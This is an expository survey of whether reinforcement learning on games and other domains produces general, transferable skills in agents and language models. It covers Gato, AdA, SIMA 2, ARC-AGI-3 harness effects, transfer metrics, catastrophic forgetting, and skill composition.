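Gato, which Scott Reed and colleagues presented in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), is a single network with 1.2 billion parameters that plays Atari games, controls a robot arm, writes captions for images and holds simple conversations. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of its 604 control tasks. But Gato learned by imitation, and most of its game data came from specialist RL agents that had to be trained first.

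The researchers held out four control tasks, then gave Gato a limited number of demonstrations of each. Earlier training helped with some of these tasks but not with the Atari game Boxing, possibly because Boxing looks so unlike the other games. When the robot arm had to stack blocks with unfamiliar shapes, Gato succeeded about half the time, about as often as a system built only for stacking.

AdA, from *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), came closer to learning new games by itself. It trained by RL in XLand, a simulated 3D world where a program generates tasks. A task might be to bring together two particular objects that don't exist at the start, so the agent has to discover which other objects turn into them on contact. AdA gets several tries at each task and earns more if it uses the early ones to find out the rules. Its weights don't change during these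 tries, so it adapts only through its memory of what it has just seen. On 30 hand-designed held-out tasks, it improved over repeated tries about as quickly as human players did.

AdA is probably the best evidence that RL on games can produce an ability to learn new ones. But its new tasks took place in the same world as its training, with the same kinds of objects and controls, and it could not play Breakout or read the game's instructions.

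SIMA 2, from 2025, is built on Google's Gemini language model and plays commercial 3D games by keyboard and mouse, following spoken or written requests. DeepMind tested it on games it had not trained on, including the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft. It completed more tasks in these games than its predecessor had, but it succeeded much less often than in its training games. It could follow requests in unfamiliar games largely because Gemini's training had already covered what trees, axes and campfires are for.

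### Whether any environment is rich enough

XLand can generate about 10⁴⁰ different tasks, far more than any agent could try. That number is a poor measure of richness, because even the twelve-digit lock has a trillion codes. XLand's tasks all involve finding, moving and combining objects. An agent can earn the highest possible reward there without reading, bargaining or understanding money, so Silver and colleagues' own account gives no reason to expect it to learn these skills.

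Developers can also train agents in generated worlds. DeepMind has let SIMA 2 practise in scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that turns a description into an explorable 3D world. The supply of such worlds is practically unlimited, but they can be only as accurate as what the generator has learned. An agent will learn incorrect chemistry if the generator's model of chemistry is wrong.

Ordinary computers may be the richest environment that is cheap to use, since an agent can write programs, search for information and operate office software on them. Luo and colleagues analysed more than 2,000 publications and found that research has moved in this direction, from physical simulations and games to language-based environments. Even in these environments, an agent has to start from a model trained on human text.

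The physical world, including the people in it, is rich enough to produce general intelligence, because it has already done so. But no available environment seems to combine that richness with the speed at which games of Go can be simulated. An agent might still become generally intelligent by training in many narrower environments in turn, if it kept what it learned in each.

### Games without instructions

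Most tests of game-playing agents measure skill after training, but *ARC-AGI-3* measures how quickly a player works out a game it has never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, built 135 games for the test and keeps 110 of them private. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or what counts as winning.

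The games assume only very basic knowledge, for example that objects persist and can collide. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures such as keys, so players can't use much of the knowledge that made the undisguised game in Dubey's experiment so easy. The designers tried to make the games different from each other. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate programs.

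The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level that an agent completes,

level score = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the median number among the human testers who completed that level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the median tester gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%, at which point the test stops. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last has a weight of 5/15. Uncompleted levels score zero, and a fast agent can't use its bonus on some levels to make up for levels it did not complete. The total is the average over all games.

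When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed every level. It discarded games that didn't meet this standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from play logs that the average tester scored 48%. A score of 100% means finishing every level about as fast as the typical successful tester, which is much better than most people do.

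At release in March 2026, the best model still scored almost nothing:

| Model | Date | Score on the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

These scores are for 55 of the private games. If each game had five levels, a player could score 0.50% by completing only the first level in each of four games at the human pace. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a rise to 30.2% four months later.

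All four are language models that were first trained on human text, so their scores are weak evidence of what an agent would learn from games alone. An entry in a 2025 preview of the benchmark came closer to learning from games alone. It was a small image network that used RL to learn which actions changed the screen, and it won with a score of 12.58% on three hidden games. It mostly worked by trying as many promising actions as possible, which the scoring is meant to discourage.

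### Why the same model scores 62.7% and 99.9%

To play a game, a language model needs a *harness*, the program that shows it each screen and passes its chosen action back to the game. With a different harness, Astra scored 99.9% on the same 55 games. The two harnesses differ mainly in what they let the model remember.

The standard harness is deliberately simple so that every company's models face the same conditions. OpenAI found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn using only its past moves and the brief notes it had chosen to write. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. That limit leaves room for about 40 screens at most, because each screen has 4,096 cells.

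The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the model developer's own memory features. It keeps the model's private reasoning between actions and, when the conversation gets too long, replaces the older part with a summary. OpenAI had tried the same two changes with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. They raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% and reduced the text it wrote by a factor of six.

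Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort on the standard harness. Because that run had so little reasoning to preserve, most of the improvement probably came from keeping a usable record of the game.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that the way earlier models received the screens did not cause their failures, since the same model could succeed with the right hand-built strategy. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness. Roitblat could fairly cite this as a case where the intelligence came from the designers.

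*DiG-bench* (2026) points to a different explanation. It includes text games that follow the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible but use short strings instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3, needed a median of 24 steps per level in these games, compared with 23 for people. The grids may have been hard to interpret, or the short strings may have left more room for the record of past moves. Either way, the March 2026 scores seem to have understated how well models could reason about unfamiliar rules.

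Critics quoted the lower figure when Astra came out. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers objected to the special harness, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the popular comparison of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixed two different tests. The standard harness is the right one for comparing models, but 99.9% is the better figure for judging whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because the human testers could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. Chollet takes a similar view in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepting general settings that are available to every customer but ruling out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

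With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human tester on 96% of levels. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while testers received about $13 per game plus $5 for each one they solved.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games were. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that developers had, deliberately or not, trained models on material like the two earlier ARC tests. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' numbering of colours, though its instructions hadn't mentioned it. A developer could similarly train a model on millions of generated games that resemble ARC-AGI-3, and Astra's score doesn't rule this out. The private games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones, which makes such training harder but not impossible.

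ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent. ARC Prize's games are deterministic and have a fixed way to win, so once a player learns what a button does, it can rely on that for the rest of the game. Running a company is less predictable, since raising prices may lose customers one year and gain them the next, and the work has no set end.

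## Carrying knowledge from one domain to another

The total training an agent needs depends heavily on how much its experience in one domain helps it in the next. Learning one task can also make an agent worse at another, and a single experiment may show both effects, depending on what researchers measure.

### Measuring transfer

Matthew Taylor and Peter Stone set out the usual measures in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2009). They compare an agent that has already trained on a *source* task with an agent that starts the *target* task from nothing. The *head start* is the difference in their scores before either has trained on the target. The *time to threshold* is how much training each needs to reach a chosen score, and the *final level* is where each stops improving. With invented figures:

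| | From scratch | After the source task |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the start | 0 | 20 |
| Steps needed to reach a score of 60 | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Final score | 90 | 80 |

Here the source task gave the agent a head start and saved it 300,000 steps, but also left it with habits that lowered its final score. Whether the transfer was positive depends on which of these measures matters to the developer.

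The savings may also disappear once training on the source task is counted. If that took a million steps, the second agent needed 1.2 million steps in total to reach a score of 60, while the first needed only 500,000. Training on the source task is worthwhile only if it helps with at least four targets of this kind, or if the developer wanted an agent for the source task anyway. Pretraining a language model involves the same tradeoff on a much larger scale, since developers do it once and use the model for thousands of tasks.

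Most transfer experiments on language models measure only the model's head start in a new domain. For example, researchers train a model on mathematics and then test it on programming without any training on programming. A head start of a few points may disappear after brief training in the new domain, and a model with no head start might still learn that domain faster. These experiments therefore provide weaker evidence about training time than their results suggest.

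### Reusing predictions when the goal changes

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by André Barreto and colleagues at DeepMind, presents an exact mechanism for transfer between tasks when the agent stays in the same environment and only the reward changes.

The method first describes each step by a few numbers called features, and writes the reward as a weighted sum of them:

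reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

For a robot that gathers things, φ₁ could be the number of apples it picks up in a step, φ₂ the number of coins, and φ₃ could be 1 for every step taken. The weights w state what each of these is worth. The agent then learns to predict, for each action, the total of every feature that will follow if it takes that action and afterwards continues with its usual policy. These predicted totals are the *successor features*, ψ. The value of an action is then

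value = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + … + w_dψ_d

and ψ doesn't depend on the weights. Suppose the robot has learned the following totals for its first move (without discounting). The old reward was 1 per apple and −0.1 per step, and the new reward is 2 per coin and −0.1 per step.

| First move | Apples | Coins | Steps | Value under the old reward | Value under the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 0 | 10 | 4 | −1 |
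| Right | 1 | 4 | 20 | −1 | 6 |

When the reward changes, the robot recalculates the last column and goes right, with no further training. If it isn't told the new weights, it can estimate them from a few rewards, because it only has to find three numbers.

The weakness is that the predictions assume the robot will carry on with its old policy after the first move. A robot that has only ever looked for apples can predict only the coins it would find by accident. Barreto and colleagues therefore store several policies, each with its own successor features, and let the agent choose whichever action has the highest value under any of them. If the predictions are exact, the result is at least as good as every stored policy on the new task. The researchers also proved that its shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

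2/(1 − γ) × (size of the largest feature vector) × (distance from the new weights to the nearest old ones)

where γ is the discount. At γ = 0.99 the first factor is 200, so the guarantee is worth something only if the new goal closely resembles an old one.

Luo and colleagues' distinction between environment and task explains why this doesn't extend to new domains. An *environment* consists of the possible states, the actions and the rules by which one state leads to another, and a *task* adds a reward, a starting point and an end. Successor features carry knowledge between tasks in one environment. If someone moves the walls in the robot's building, going right may no longer lead to any coins, and every stored total is wrong even though the features still make sense. If the new reward is for mushrooms, which the robot never counted, no choice of weights can express it.

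Chess and algebra share no states or actions, so an agent that has learned chess has no stored predictions to look up when it turns to algebra. To use what it learned, it would first need a description in which a chess position and an equation have something in common. Finding that description is most of the problem of transfer. Text is one possible candidate, since language models read and write both chess and algebra as text.

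### When updates conflict

A single network that learns several tasks has to store them all in the same weights. Suppose that the direction which most improves task A is (6, 0), in a network with only two weights, and that the direction for task B is (−1, 1). Training on both together follows the sum, (5, 1). A small step in that direction changes each task's score in proportion to the product of the step with the task's own direction:

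A: 6 × 5 + 0 × 1 = 30

B: −1 × 5 + 1 × 1 = −4

Task A improves and task B gets worse because A's larger rewards give it most of the influence over the sum. If the developer divides A's reward by six, A's direction shrinks to (1, 0), the sum becomes (0, 1), and B improves while A stays the same. So rescaling rewards can change which task benefits, but it doesn't resolve the conflict.

In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), Tianhe Yu and colleagues remove from each direction the part that opposes the other. In this example, A's direction becomes (3, 3) and B's becomes (0, 1). Their sum, (3, 4), raises A's score by 18 and B's by 1. Both tasks can improve because the original directions are not exact opposites. If two tasks require opposite behaviour in situations that the network can't tell apart, no adjustment to the updates will help.

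Conflicts of this kind have not stopped language models from learning many games together. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 games drawn as grids of characters. They kept the total reward of every game between −1 and 1 so that none would dominate. After 100 updates, the average return on new levels had risen from 0.012 to 0.319. The gains were uneven, and returns on the games modelled on Procgen were still below zero at the end.

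### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

When an agent learns tasks one after another, updates for a new task can overwrite what it learned from an old one. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums in which one number was 1, then on sums in which one number was 2, and it soon could no longer do the first set. They called this *catastrophic interference*, though researchers now usually call it catastrophic forgetting. A network can forget a task it is no longer trained on even if it has enough capacity for both, which makes this problem different from conflict during joint training.

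The simplest way to prevent forgetting is to keep practising old tasks, but then the amount of training grows with every task the agent has learned. *Progressive Neural Networks*, by Andrei Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind (2016), introduced a method that avoids forgetting altogether. It freezes the network that learned the first task and adds a second network for the second task, with connections that let it use what the first one computes. Each later network can draw on all the earlier ones. In tests on Atari games, earlier training helped with 8 of 12 later games and harmed performance on 2.

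Nothing can overwrite a frozen network, but the system grows with each new task. With 100 tasks, it contains 100 networks and 4,950 sets of connections between pairs of them. The agent also has to know which task it faces to use the right network. It can get that information from a game console, but often can't get it outside games.

A different fault is *loss of plasticity*, the declining ability to learn that continual backpropagation addresses. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. In one setting, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers achieves, even though the later tasks were no harder. Over time, many of the network's units stopped responding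 to their inputs, and its weights grew large. Loss of plasticity also occurred in RL, where a simulated walking robot coped worse and worse as its friction with the ground kept changing.

Continual backpropagation largely prevented the decline by resetting little-used units. But resetting units does not restore old knowledge and may destroy some of it. An agent that learns for a lifetime needs to keep what it knows and stay able to learn, and measures that help with one can interfere with the other. It is also unclear how soon a large language model would lose plasticity, since these experiments used much smaller networks and changed the task thousands of times.

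### Whether RL forgets less than imitation

Language models also lose existing abilities as they learn new ones. *CARE-RL* (2026) lists this loss as one of the two main difficulties in training a model by RL across several domains. However, recent work suggests that RL causes less of it than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples.

Idan Shenfeld and colleagues offered an explanation in *RL's Razor* (2025). They found that how much a model forgets depends mostly on how far training moves its answers on the new task from its earlier ones. A task usually has many correct answers. RL reinforces those the model already produces, so it tends to settle on correct answers close to the model's earlier ones, whereas imitation pulls the model towards whatever the teacher wrote. In a small artificial task, the researchers could calculate which correct answers were closest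 to the original model's. A model trained to imitate those forgot even less than one trained by RL. RL's advantage therefore comes from keeping the model close to its original answers, which imitation can also do when its examples are chosen that way.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues studied the same question in mathematics. They tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the improvement had not carried over to other subjects. They then trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone. The copies trained by RL generally also improved in other domains, while those trained by imitation often lost general abilities.

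A replication in 2026 makes this look less regular. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used the same mathematics data on a Qwen model and on Google's Gemma model, which has 12 billion parameters. Scores are percentages:

| Test | Qwen at the start | After imitation | After RL | Gemma at the start | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
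| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling other programs) | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 1.6 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 1.6 | 78.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |

On 14 tests outside mathematics, RL raised Qwen's score on eight and lowered it on six. It raised Gemma's score on four and lowered it on ten, mostly by small amounts. Even though both models had trained on the same problems, planning improved in Qwen and declined in Gemma, while tool use declined in Qwen and improved in Gemma. Imitation lowered ten of Qwen's scores and all 14 of Gemma's. RL therefore caused less forgetting than imitation, but whether it helped in other domains depended heavily on the model.

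The comparison with imitation is also somewhat unfair. The imitation runs used a learning rate 50 times higher, and Qwen learned far more mathematics from them, so one would expect larger side effects. The worked examples came from a bigger Qwen model, whose style was more foreign to Gemma.

Some of the largest score changes probably have little to do with knowledge. Qwen's CoQA score more than quadrupled after training on mathematics, which can hardly have taught it to understand a passage of text. CoQA grades an answer by how closely its words match a reference, so a model that answers briefly will score much better than one that rambles. Both imitation models scored 0.0% on HaluEval, which asks whether an answer contains made-up information. Random guessing would get some of those questions right, so a zero suggests that the models no longer answered in a form the grading program could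 read.

### How a change of strategy spreads

Cheng and Huang's group propose a simple model of how training on some problems affects others. Before answering, a language model in effect chooses a strategy, such as solving an equation or trying every case. RL makes strategies that work on the training problems more likely, and the change spreads to problems that look similar. With a single training problem, the chance of using strategy z on a new problem becomes proportional to

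(old chance on the new problem) × (new chance in training ÷ old chance in training)ᶜ

where c measures how similar the two problems look to the model. Suppose RL raises the use of algebra on the training problem from 50% to 90%, and lowers the use of trial and error from 50% to 10%. On a new problem, the model used algebra 60% of the time and trial and error 40%. If c is 1, the new proportions are 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08 to 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the model now uses algebra 93% of the time. If algebra solves the new problem, the model appears to have transferred its skill. If only trial and error does, its chance of success has fallen from 40% to 7%, and it appears to have forgotten something.

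This explains how one training run can produce both gains and losses, and why two models with different starting preferences can move in opposite directions. But it assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't show whether RL ever adds one. To check, the researchers collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model before and after RL, and used a language model to sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the answers after RL followed a strategy that had not appeared in the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to rule out that the original model occasionally used those strategies.

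### Training in one domain, testing in six

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) reported the broadest experiment on transfer between domains in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They collected problems in six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a piece of code does without running it) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time and tested each model on all six.

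Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on problems from other domains, but they improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless they had trained on those domains. The pattern was much the same at both model sizes. In a seventh run, a model trained on all 18,000 problems did about as well in each domain as one trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better, so the six domains hardly interfered with each other.

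Training a model on mathematics can give it narrow skills. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics model from another group with 7 billion parameters, scored 80.8% on a standard mathematics test, slightly more than the 77.3% scored by a model of the same size that the researchers had trained on 92,000 problems from all six domains. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and owns which pet, the mathematics model scored 1.0% and the broader model 39.4%. These puzzles require step-by-step deduction, which one might expect mathematics to teach.

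Cheng and Hao's group suggests that pretraining accounts for the difference. In their explanation, the Qwen models' pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any RL could bring that knowledge out. The data contained much less from the other three domains, so the models still had to learn them. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure what the data contained, and test difficulty could explain part of the pattern. Within mathematics and programming, training on other domains readily improved scores on the easier tests but helped much less on the harder ones. It barely improved scores on the hardest tests, including the ARC-AGI grid puzzles.

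Harder training problems also made transfer worse. When the researchers kept mainly the difficult mathematics problems, the smaller model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a test of simple programming, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. A developer would therefore choose different training problems for mathematical skill than for general ability.

Differences in reward also weaken comparisons between domains. As Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where and What to Reward?*, researchers who change the training domain often change the kind of reward too, for instance from a program that checks answers to a network that judges them. In the six-domain experiment, a small language model graded the science answers while fixed rules or tests graded the rest, so a difference between the science and logic results could come from the grading.

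Other results give more evidence of transfer. Cheng and Huang's group added 5,000 programming problems to their 48,000 mathematics problems and trained Qwen for the same number of steps. It scored 46.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 33.1% after training on mathematics alone, so the programming problems evidently helped with mathematics. Each score comes from a single training run.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports transfer in language models that learn to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent. RL on command-line sessions alone raised the score for command lines from 32.8 to 47.0. Scores also rose for software projects (52.0 to 63.5), web searches (20.2 to 32.0) and calls to external tools (53.5 to 58.5). The paper attributes this to general knowledge of how environments behave. But the gains appeared within ten training steps, which is very little time to acquire such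 knowledge. It seems more likely that the model already knew roughly how these systems respond and learned what kind of prediction would earn a reward.

### From games to mathematics

Two papers from 2025 reported that a model can learn to reason by training on games. If so, developers would have an unlimited supply of cheap training material.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by having them play noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker against themselves. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one card from a deck of three, and there is one round of betting. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move, and the only reward was the result of the game. After 400 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had raised its average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5%. A copy trained to imitate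 25,000 games played by a stronger model reached 39.7%.

The training included no mathematics problems. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that habits from the games, such as working through cases one at a time and calculating expected values, also appeared in the mathematics answers. Playing against a fixed opponent did not work because the model learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses.

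In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen vision-language model on two games. In one, it steered a snake towards apples on a 10-by-10 board while competing with another snake. In the other, it judged whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. On average across three tests of mathematics with diagrams, the model did better than one trained on mathematics. The snake game helped most with questions about coordinates, and the rotation game helped most with questions about angles and lengths.

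That match between game and question is the best evidence that particular skills carried over. However, the instructions for the games contained mathematical advice written by another language model. For Snake, the advice was to find the nearest apple by calculating distances along the grid. The researchers found that this advice was important for the gains in mathematics, so the model was partly practising mathematics while it played.

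The same model also played seven Atari games that it had never trained on, and its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251. Ms. Pacman accounts for 700 points of that 998-point gain. In Breakout its score fell from 9 to 0, and in Pong it lost as badly as before.

Later studies have found similar gains, but with more qualifications. *Stratagem* (2026), which builds on SPIRAL, reports that in six of nine tests, training on several games gave better results than training on one. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), training on game moves ranked by a search program raised a small Qwen model's average on six mathematics tests from 24.1% to 36.6%. The paper describes the transfer as conditional, because neither learning to make legal moves nor writing longer reasoning was enough by itself. In *Game2Real-Bench* (2026), researchers did no training but showed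 25 models a solved game before asking a practical question about an image. This raised scores on questions about satisfying constraints by 4.9 points on average, but lowered overall accuracy by 1.3 points.

The GlyphBench experiment allows the most direct comparison between games and other training material. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained further copies of their model on 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems, with the same method. They then gave every copy 3,100 puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym:

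| Training | Correct answers | 
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| 100 programming problems | 59.0% |
| 100 mathematics problems | 62.3% |
| 100 games | 63.5% |

Games came out 1.2 points ahead of mathematics, but they had an advantage because a game can produce new levels indefinitely, while the mathematics copy was trained on the same 100 problems repeatedly. The mathematics copy did better when answers had a shorter length limit. Each figure also comes from one training run, so another run might reverse the 1.2-point difference.

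Training on games substantially improved performance on short puzzles but had no detectable effect on the harder work that developers care about most. On competition mathematics, the model got 78.6% correct before training and 78.4% after. On two sets of real software problems, one score fell by 2.4 points and the other rose by 0.9, and either change could be due to chance.

### What actually carries over

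A model could improve in a domain outside its RL training because RL brought out knowledge from pretraining, because the model learned general reasoning habits, or because the test overlapped with its training data. Some experiments can distinguish these explanations because they lead to different predictions.

If RL mainly brings out existing knowledge, the content of the training should hardly matter. Rulin Shao and colleagues tested an extreme case in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by rewarding a Qwen mathematics model at random. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Llama models gained little or nothing from random rewards. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so most of Qwen's improvement must have come from abilities it already had.

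The results from Kuhn poker fit this account. Training on that game alone raised the Qwen model's average to 43.4% and produced nine tenths of the gain from training on all three games. Kuhn poker has only three cards and involves very little mathematics. The rewards provided at most about 10 kilobytes of information, given 400 steps, 128 samples per step and three possible results per game. Liu and colleagues also found that a standard Llama model gained only 2.0 points, while a Llama variant with extra pretraining on mathematics gained 8.0. The pretraining account predicts a larger gain for the variant, although the two models differ in other ways too, since the standard model had already learned to follow instructions.

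One general habit that could carry over is finishing an answer within the space allowed. The GlyphBench model ran out of space in 22.6% of its answers to the puzzles before it trained on games, and in 6.5% afterwards. If every unfinished answer counted as wrong, about 72% of its finished answers were right before training and 68% afterwards, so its whole gain could come from finishing more often. The lower percentage doesn't mean that the model reasoned worse, because the newly finished answers were probably to harder puzzles. Training on mathematics or programming also made the model finish more often, so this habit doesn't explain why training on games helped slightly more than either.

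Learning the expected answer format is a similar effect. The search-distillation paper and SPIRAL both started from the same small Qwen model and used six mathematics tests with the same names. The untrained model averaged 24.1% in the search-distillation paper and 32.4% in SPIRAL. This eight-point difference apparently came from how researchers asked and graded the questions, and it is two thirds as large as the search-distillation paper's gain from games. Researchers can control for this by teaching the model the answer format before measuring transfer. Cheng and Hao's group partly did this by training every model until its scores stopped rising, so that none was still learning the format.

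The best check for overlap with the test is to use questions written after the model's pretraining. Mingqi Wu and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). When they showed a Qwen mathematics model the first 60% of each question in the test that Shao's group had used, it completed more than half of the questions word for word. It could not do this for a newer set. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards stopped helping and only correct rewards worked. This undermines the many claims about transfer to mathematics that rest on Qwen models and older tests. The puzzles in Reasoning Gym are safer because a program generates them, but some are themselves games. GlyphBench's gain remained without the games, at 9.6 points on the other puzzles with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

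Some transfer involves more than better formatting or remembered questions. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle in which robots move boxes, Cheng and Huang's group gave each model 1,024 attempts per problem. The original Qwen model solved 34% of the problems at least once, compared with 51% after RL on mathematics and 67% after RL on mathematics and programming. Greater consistency alone should not produce such large gains with that many attempts. On the GPQA science questions, though, the same training slightly reduced the share the model solved at least once, from 100% to 97.5% with mathematics alone.

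A cleaner test would control a model's pretraining data. Researchers could pretrain two models on the same text, but remove all mathematics from the second model's data, then train both on games and finally on mathematics. If training on games builds general reasoning, the second model should learn mathematics faster than a copy that never played. If it only brings out abilities acquired in pretraining, it should make no difference to how fast that model learns mathematics. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe used this kind of control within a single artificial language, and extending it to several domains would mean pretraining larger models from scratch.

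## Combining skills from different domains

A student who learns algebra in a mathematics class and later uses it in physics applies one skill in a new domain, but many tasks need several skills at once. Suppose a company wants to know whether changing part of a drug molecule would take the drug outside a competitor's patent. A chemist can predict how the new molecule will behave, and a patent lawyer knows which differences matter in court. Someone also has to turn the legal standard into a chemical question and the chemist's answer into a legal argument, which neither the chemist's nor the lawyer's training covers.

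A learner that can reuse skills but can't combine them has to practise every combination separately, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of skills.

### Counting the combinations

From 1,000 skills, one can choose three in

(1,000 × 999 × 998) ÷ 6 ≈ 166 million

ways, and four in about 41 billion. At a modest 1,000 episodes per combination, practising every set of three would take 166 billion episodes, about 31,000 times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through. Sets of four would take about 250 times more again. The count is higher still if order matters and skills can repeat. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) puts the number of tasks with T steps at nᵀ, where n is the number of skills, and concludes that a general system can't learn each task from scratch. With 1,000 skills and ten steps, there are 10³⁰ tasks.

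At 1,000 episodes per skill, a learner that can combine skills would need a million episodes to learn 1,000 skills separately, plus more training to learn how to combine them.

Even if most combinations are useless, a developer would have to know which ones to train on, and in research the valuable combinations are often those that nobody has tried. If only one set of three in 10,000 were worth learning, and the developer could identify them, about 17,000 sets would remain. Practising those would take 17 million episodes, which is feasible.

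Combining skills may also require learning many separate connections rather than one general ability. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, distinguish skills, such as substituting one expression into another, from *routing*, which determines where each intermediate result goes next. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model can handle a new combination if every local connection it needs appeared in training. If each connection links two skills, 1,000 skills have 499,500 possible connections, about 500 times the number of skills but far fewer than the 166 million possible combinations of three. A shared format such as text could reduce the number of connections to learn, since one way of passing on a result would then work for many skills.

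Combining skills to reduce the experience an agent needs is an older idea than today's language models. *Learning to Compose Skills* (2017) uses the example of Pac-Man, where the player has to collect pellets while avoiding ghosts. Earlier methods usually switched between the two skills. The 2017 method instead learned a function that blends them so that the agent does both at once, and it learned faster than a method that put skills in sequence. The agent learns each skill once and can then use it in many combinations.

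### Why reward may favour shortcuts

A language model can do very well in programming contests and still leave predictable bugs throughout a large codebase. One explanation is that RL teaches the model a particular way of thinking for each familiar type of problem, but not how to work out what a new problem requires. RL keeps reinforcing shortcuts, such as recognising a standard contest problem and filling in the standard solution, because they often succeed and the model keeps using them. The model rarely tries a more general procedure, such as working out how all the parts of a program have to fit together, so RL has few chances to reinforce it.

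A result that Kong and colleagues prove about any feature of an answer shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the model uses the general procedure in a share q of its attempts, and that it succeeds with probability g when it does and s when it uses the shortcut. Among successful attempts, the share that used the general procedure exceeds q by

q(1 − q)(g − s) ÷ (overall pass rate)

Suppose the general procedure succeeds 90% of the time and the shortcut 60%. If the model uses the general procedure in half its attempts, that procedure produces 60% of the successes, which is a clear signal. If the model uses it once in 1,000 attempts, it produces only 0.15% of the successes, and a batch of 1,024 attempts will contain about one example. The general procedure gains a little each time, so it might still take over eventually, but RL improves the shortcut too. Once the shortcut solves 95% of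 the training problems, it succeeds more often than the general procedure, and RL makes the general procedure even rarer. If the shortcut always succeeds, the model learns nothing more from those problems.

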